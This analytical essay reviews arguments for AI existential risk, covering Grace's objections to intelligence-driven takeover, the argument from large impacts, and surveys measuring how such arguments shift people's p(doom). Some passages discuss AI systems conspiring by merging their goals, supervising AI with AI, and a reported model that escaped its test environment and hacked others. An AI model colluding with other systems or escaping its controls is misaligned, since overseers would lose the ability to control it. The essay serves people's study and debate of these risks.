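AI Impacts' remaining objection is that intelligence is only one source of power. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also give power, and AI systems may have little of any of them. Grace sees no reason to assume that an advantage in intelligence will eventually outweigh all the others. People with an IQ of 130 seem to earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, an advantage far too small to give them control of the world.

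More fundamentally, Grace argues that human power comes mostly from shared culture. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, because the American has inherited the discoveries of millions of people and can coordinate with millions more. An AI twice as clever as any person would therefore not get technology twice as good. If it were paid, it could buy a larger share of the technology everyone else uses, but it might not gain even that if its wages went to its owners.

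The same point applies to research. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the century, working on it. Grace allows an exception for problems that depend on the single best mind. If no person can solve a problem, adding more people of the same ability may not help, so an AI slightly better than the best person could surpass all of society at once. Parts of mathematics may well be like this, which is another reason not to generalise from the Navier–Stokes solution.

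Grace concedes that AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. Critics pressed this point, since a large population of AI systems could have a culture of its own. On their view, her objection shows only that a takeover would come later. Jenner and Treutlein accordingly argue that people will keep building more capable systems until some of them can defeat humanity, and they leave aside whether a somewhat superhuman AI could do so.

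A commenter on their reply answered that this threshold will keep moving. An AI that could take over the world of 2022 might fail against a later world with better methods of control and other AI systems to help enforce them. The commenter compared AI systems to soldiers. Spain began its conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 men, and a modern force could presumably conquer it with far fewer. Yet no single soldier today can take over a small city, because other soldiers have modern weapons too. Coups need many people to conspire, and many fail because the conspirators can't trust one another.

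One of the two authors admitted that their reply hadn't dealt with this well, but expected AI to improve faster than people's ability to manage it. Other AI systems might make up for that shortfall, but this depends on how well AI can be used to supervise AI, which neither side claimed to know. A very fast jump in capabilities would leave society no time to adapt.

Much also depends on whether AI systems would conspire more successfully than soldiers do. Erdil thought they might, because two systems with different goals could agree to replace themselves with a new one that pursued a weighted mixture of both goals. Fernandez doubted that this would be easy, because large neural networks may understand their own workings no better than people understand their own brains. If so, neither system could prove that it would keep the agreement.

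A conspiracy may not be necessary. The author's more robust worry was that people would still own the economy on paper but find it increasingly hard to get what they wanted from it. The commenter replied that people already deal with corporations and states that can outwit them, and are much better off than in the Stone Age. The author accepted that things might keep improving for a while, but thought they could get worse once AI systems pursued imperfect measures of human welfare hard enough.

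## The argument from large impacts and the 2024 survey

The replies to the competent-agents argument mostly turn on what AI systems will want and how much power they can get. The argument from large impacts needs no view on either question. It starts from the much less controversial claim that AI will change the world a great deal. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) gives it in five steps:

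1. Advanced AI will probably have a large impact on the world at the time, compared with other developments.
2. It is therefore more likely than other developments to affect humanity's long-term path.
3. All else being equal, developments with larger effects on the future are more likely to be worth influencing.
4. All else might not be equal, because some developments are easier to influence than others, but AI currently looks tractable to influence.
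5. So advanced AI is especially likely to be worth trying to influence.

### Ngo's and Garfinkel's versions

Ngo (2019) wrote *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* after a conference where people had very different reasons for thinking AI safety important. The paper distinguishes six arguments and puts the one from large impacts last, as the most general. The weak version of this argument is that AI will be at least as big an economic jump as the industrial revolution, and will therefore affect the long-term future. The strong version, the argument from the "most intelligent species", is that humans should expect to lose control to AI much more intelligent than they are, unless someone finds a reliable way to prevent it.

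The strong version predicts a disaster, while the weak one makes no specific prediction. AI Impacts treats the strong version as a separate argument, now called the "second species" argument, so the five steps correspond only to the weak one.

Ngo took the weak version from Ben Garfinkel's talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), which gave it three premises: effects on future generations matter most, technology will probably make the future very different, and AI stands out among the technologies likely to cause especially large changes. AI Impacts quotes these premises but omits that Garfinkel largely accepted them and then denied that they show people ought to work on AI.

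The premises leave out whether early action can improve the outcome. Electricity, the steam engine and the wheel changed the world enormously, but it is hard to think of anything someone involved early on could have done to make the long-run results foreseeably better. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people today probably couldn't have achieved much.

Step 4 fills this gap by asserting that AI is tractable, but AI Impacts gives no reason to think so. Ngo offers one as a personal guess: AI will probably develop faster than industry did, so power will be more concentrated during the transition, which should make the long-term effects easier to influence. But concentration could also make them harder to influence, because outsiders may have less sway over a few very powerful companies than over many weak ones.

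Garfinkel saw some force in another reason: people may hand more and more control to machines until they can no longer take it back. An irreversible handover would clearly be worth influencing, but people today can't do much about it if it takes a thousand years, and in 2018 Garfinkel didn't expect it any time soon. Anyone who now expects it within a decade or two should think people today can do more about it. Garfinkel was still fairly optimistic about work on AI, partly because fewer than a hundred people were then working on its safety or governance with the very long term in mind.

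### An argument for influence, not for danger

AI Impacts calls this an argument for existential risk, but its conclusion is only that AI is worth trying to influence. Suppose AI is certain to make the world either five or ten times richer, depending on early decisions. All five steps could then hold without anyone being in danger. To support a conclusion about existential risk, the argument would also need the premises that some of AI's possible outcomes are existential catastrophes and that these are not extremely unlikely. The competent-agents argument is meant to show this, so the argument from large impacts can't replace it.

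Step 2 also doesn't strictly follow from step 1, because an event can be enormous at the time and have little lasting effect. Garfinkel doubts that a mid-sized war, by historical standards, would have much effect on the very long run. Choices about the major religions have lasted for thousands of years, but Garfinkel finds very few other decisions that lasted even hundreds.

Ngo makes a more modest claim than step 5, that further *investigation* into how to direct AI's impact could prove very valuable. This is easier to defend because it doesn't require already knowing that AI is tractable.

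### Stakes and influence

The most general of AI Impacts' six counterarguments is that the whole argument is a heuristic that isn't strictly true, and that nobody knows how true it is.

It is unclear what counts as one development. Modern science might be one, and so might global agriculture surviving for another year. AI could be a single development, or each tweak to an algorithm could be one. A development that is defined more broadly has a bigger impact, so AI may seem unusually important partly because people happen to have one word for all of it.

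An impact also has to be large compared with something, such as a world without AI or one that stays like the present forever. Both are very unlikely, and AI Impacts asks why the difference between either of them and a world with AI should determine how valuable it is to influence AI.

Scale is a good guide when one of the options is trivial. For example, people can tell that choosing a flavour of jam isn't worth half an hour without working out its long-term effects. Scale is a much worse guide to choosing between work on AI and work on improving institutions, because both are vaguely big and one person's effect on either is likely to be tiny. AI Impacts adds that ease of influence matters as much as the stakes, so the calculation should include it as a quantity.

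An example with invented figures shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose that in one cause the good outcome is better than the bad one by 1,000 units, and a million dollars raises the chance of the good outcome by 0.001 percentage points, which is worth 0.01 units in expectation. In a second cause the difference is only 50 units, but a million dollars raises the chance by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth 0.05 units. The second cause is then five times as good a use of the money, although its stakes are a twentieth as large. If the money instead raised the chance in the first cause by 0.01 percentage points, the first cause would be twice as good as the second. The claim in Step 4 is only that AI "looks tractable", which could describe an influence of either 0.001 or 0.01 percentage points.

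Multiplying stakes by influence makes it much less important where one development ends and another begins. Suppose someone bundles ten equally important developments into one. The stakes are ten times as large, but an action that affects only one of the ten has a tenth as much influence over the bundle, so the product is the same. The choice of comparison also stops mattering, because the calculation uses only the difference between the outcomes that the action makes more likely and those it makes less likely. But someone who can do this calculation doesn't need the argument from large impacts, because the calculation doesn't use AI's total impact.

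The last objection is that "influencing developments" may be the wrong way to look for valuable things to do. It leaves out many actions that aren't a response to what other people are doing, such as starting something new.

### The list of ten arguments

The list Grace and Young published in August 2024 contains arguments from competent non-aligned agents, a second species, loss of control via inferiority, loss of control via speed, human non-alignment, catastrophic tools, powerful black boxes, multi-agent dynamics, large impacts and expert opinion. Their version of the argument from large impacts has only two steps: AI will have very large impacts relative to the scale of human society, and large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks.

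This version is at least about risk. But the full page, which Young last edited in the same month, still has the old five steps, so readers who follow the summary's link find an argument for a different conclusion. The wiki's copy of the list also names Ngo among the people who "probably endorse" the argument, although Ngo had written of all six arguments, "I don't necessarily endorse them myself". The blog version more fairly says only that Ngo discussed the argument favourably.

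Grace and Young give two new objections to the short version. First, producing electricity worldwide has a huge impact compared with stopping, but they don't consider electricity producers an existential risk for that reason. Second, leaving the house may have a large impact on the world because of the butterfly effect, in which minor changes have large and unpredictable consequences, so by the argument's reasoning perhaps nobody should leave the house.

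A defender could answer that electricity production keeps the world roughly as it is, whereas AI would change it. The premise should then probably be about large *changes*. Leaving the house seems about as likely to prevent a distant disaster as to cause one, so that risk is no reason to stay in. But AI might prevent disasters too, and the two steps give no reason to expect it to cause more than it prevents. They also don't establish how large the risk is, since an increase from one in a billion to one in a million would make the second step true.

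### The survey

Grace and Young were curious whether the arguments they found least compelling would also fail to persuade the public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the four polls they ran, with around 570 people in total and 500 in the main one. Participants came from the online panel Positly, and as far as AI Impacts recalled, they only had to be in America.

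Participants first gave their p(doom), the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their p(doom) again. One of the eleven was a control. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its conclusion was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

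In the first poll, each argument had counterarguments under it. Afterwards 21 people lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. People who lowered it often said they found the argument fairly compelling. This confused Grace and Young, who eventually decided that the counterarguments were responsible for the decreases. In the main poll, which did not include counterarguments, 20% of people raised their p(doom), 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The mean rose by about 1.3 percentage points, not counting the control.

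Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between these polls. But Grace and Young didn't randomly assign people within one poll to see counterarguments or not, so something else may have contributed. The rise in the main poll is less certain. If everyone who changed their answer had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least as uneven as 100 to 75 would occur about 7% of the time.

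People raised their p(doom) most after reading the arguments about human non-alignment, catastrophic tools or speed, which Grace describes as normal human processes getting out of hand. The arguments about competent agents, second species and inferiority formed the next group. The large impacts argument was near the bottom, along with black boxes, multi-agent dynamics and the control, and expert opinion came last.

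This order deserves little weight. Dividing five hundred people among eleven arguments leaves about 45 for each. Perhaps nine of those moved up and seven moved down, so a few people could change an argument's place.

The control argument, that AI will make a lot of music, ranked third from the bottom at raising p(doom) but third from the top in how compelling people found it. Grace took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell arguments from random noise. A milder explanation is that people rated the claim itself, and the claim about music is quite convincing. If so, we can learn little about existential risk from the ratings, and the changes in p(doom) are better evidence. But those changes are also hard to interpret. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and went from 26% to 0%.

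The answers also depended on how people entered them. With a slider, people changed their answers more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. When they chose from buttons for ranges of probability, they gave substantially lower figures before seeing any argument. Young suggested that the buttons for "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Grace calls the survey "small and scrappy" and says it involved no careful analysis or error checking.

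Expert opinion may have come last because the argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, while participants' own answers had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. Someone who trusted experts and had guessed 24% should have lowered their estimate, so the result is compatible with people taking experts seriously. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog offers a similar explanation and adds that people probably overstate their p(doom), since the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected a one in nine chance of extinction.

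Another commenter suggestion was to add a response after each counterargument, in future surveys and especially on the wiki. This might just reverse the effect again, but it might also cancel out the effect of seeing that a counterargument exists. It seems like a good idea because Grace's pages put counterarguments after the argument and mostly leave them unanswered, much as the first poll did, so some readers may come away less worried because of the reading order.

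### Later tests

AI experts don't seem easy to persuade either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) surveyed 111 of them and gave each expert one of four readings at random. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the control was a *Wired* article on AI that didn't discuss existential risk. Field measured agreement with statements such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" before and after the reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the readings had similar effects.

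Field thinks this supports the view that experts have robust worldviews. That may be true, but only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. A sample that small would probably miss an effect the size of the one in the AI Impacts poll.

A live talk seems to have shifted views more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard talk where Soares argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the mean p(doom) rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimates and 6 lowering them. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

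The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject and had to assume in their answers that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their figures aren't comparable with those from the online panel. There was no control group, and some of them may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. But Kestin put counterarguments to Soares, who could answer them, and p(doom) still went up. That fits the idea that counterarguments lower p(doom) mainly when they go unanswered. The support is weak because listening to someone for an hour differs from reading a few numbered lines in many other ways.

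People's beliefs about the risk are also separate from what would make them act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to choose the most and least compelling of various messages about AI. Of the six themes, jobs did best and existential risk did worst. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran experiments with 10,800 people and likewise found much more concern about immediate risks than existential ones.

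None of Grace's ten arguments relies on a real incident, which may make them less persuasive to the public. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which warnings from the heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the next round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and participants then found catastrophic risks much more plausible. The consultancy was looking for messages in favour of regulation and also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole difference.

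The public's starting point may also have changed since 2024. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a September poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. The poll didn't measure p(doom), so it can't show how far the averages of 24% and 11% have moved.
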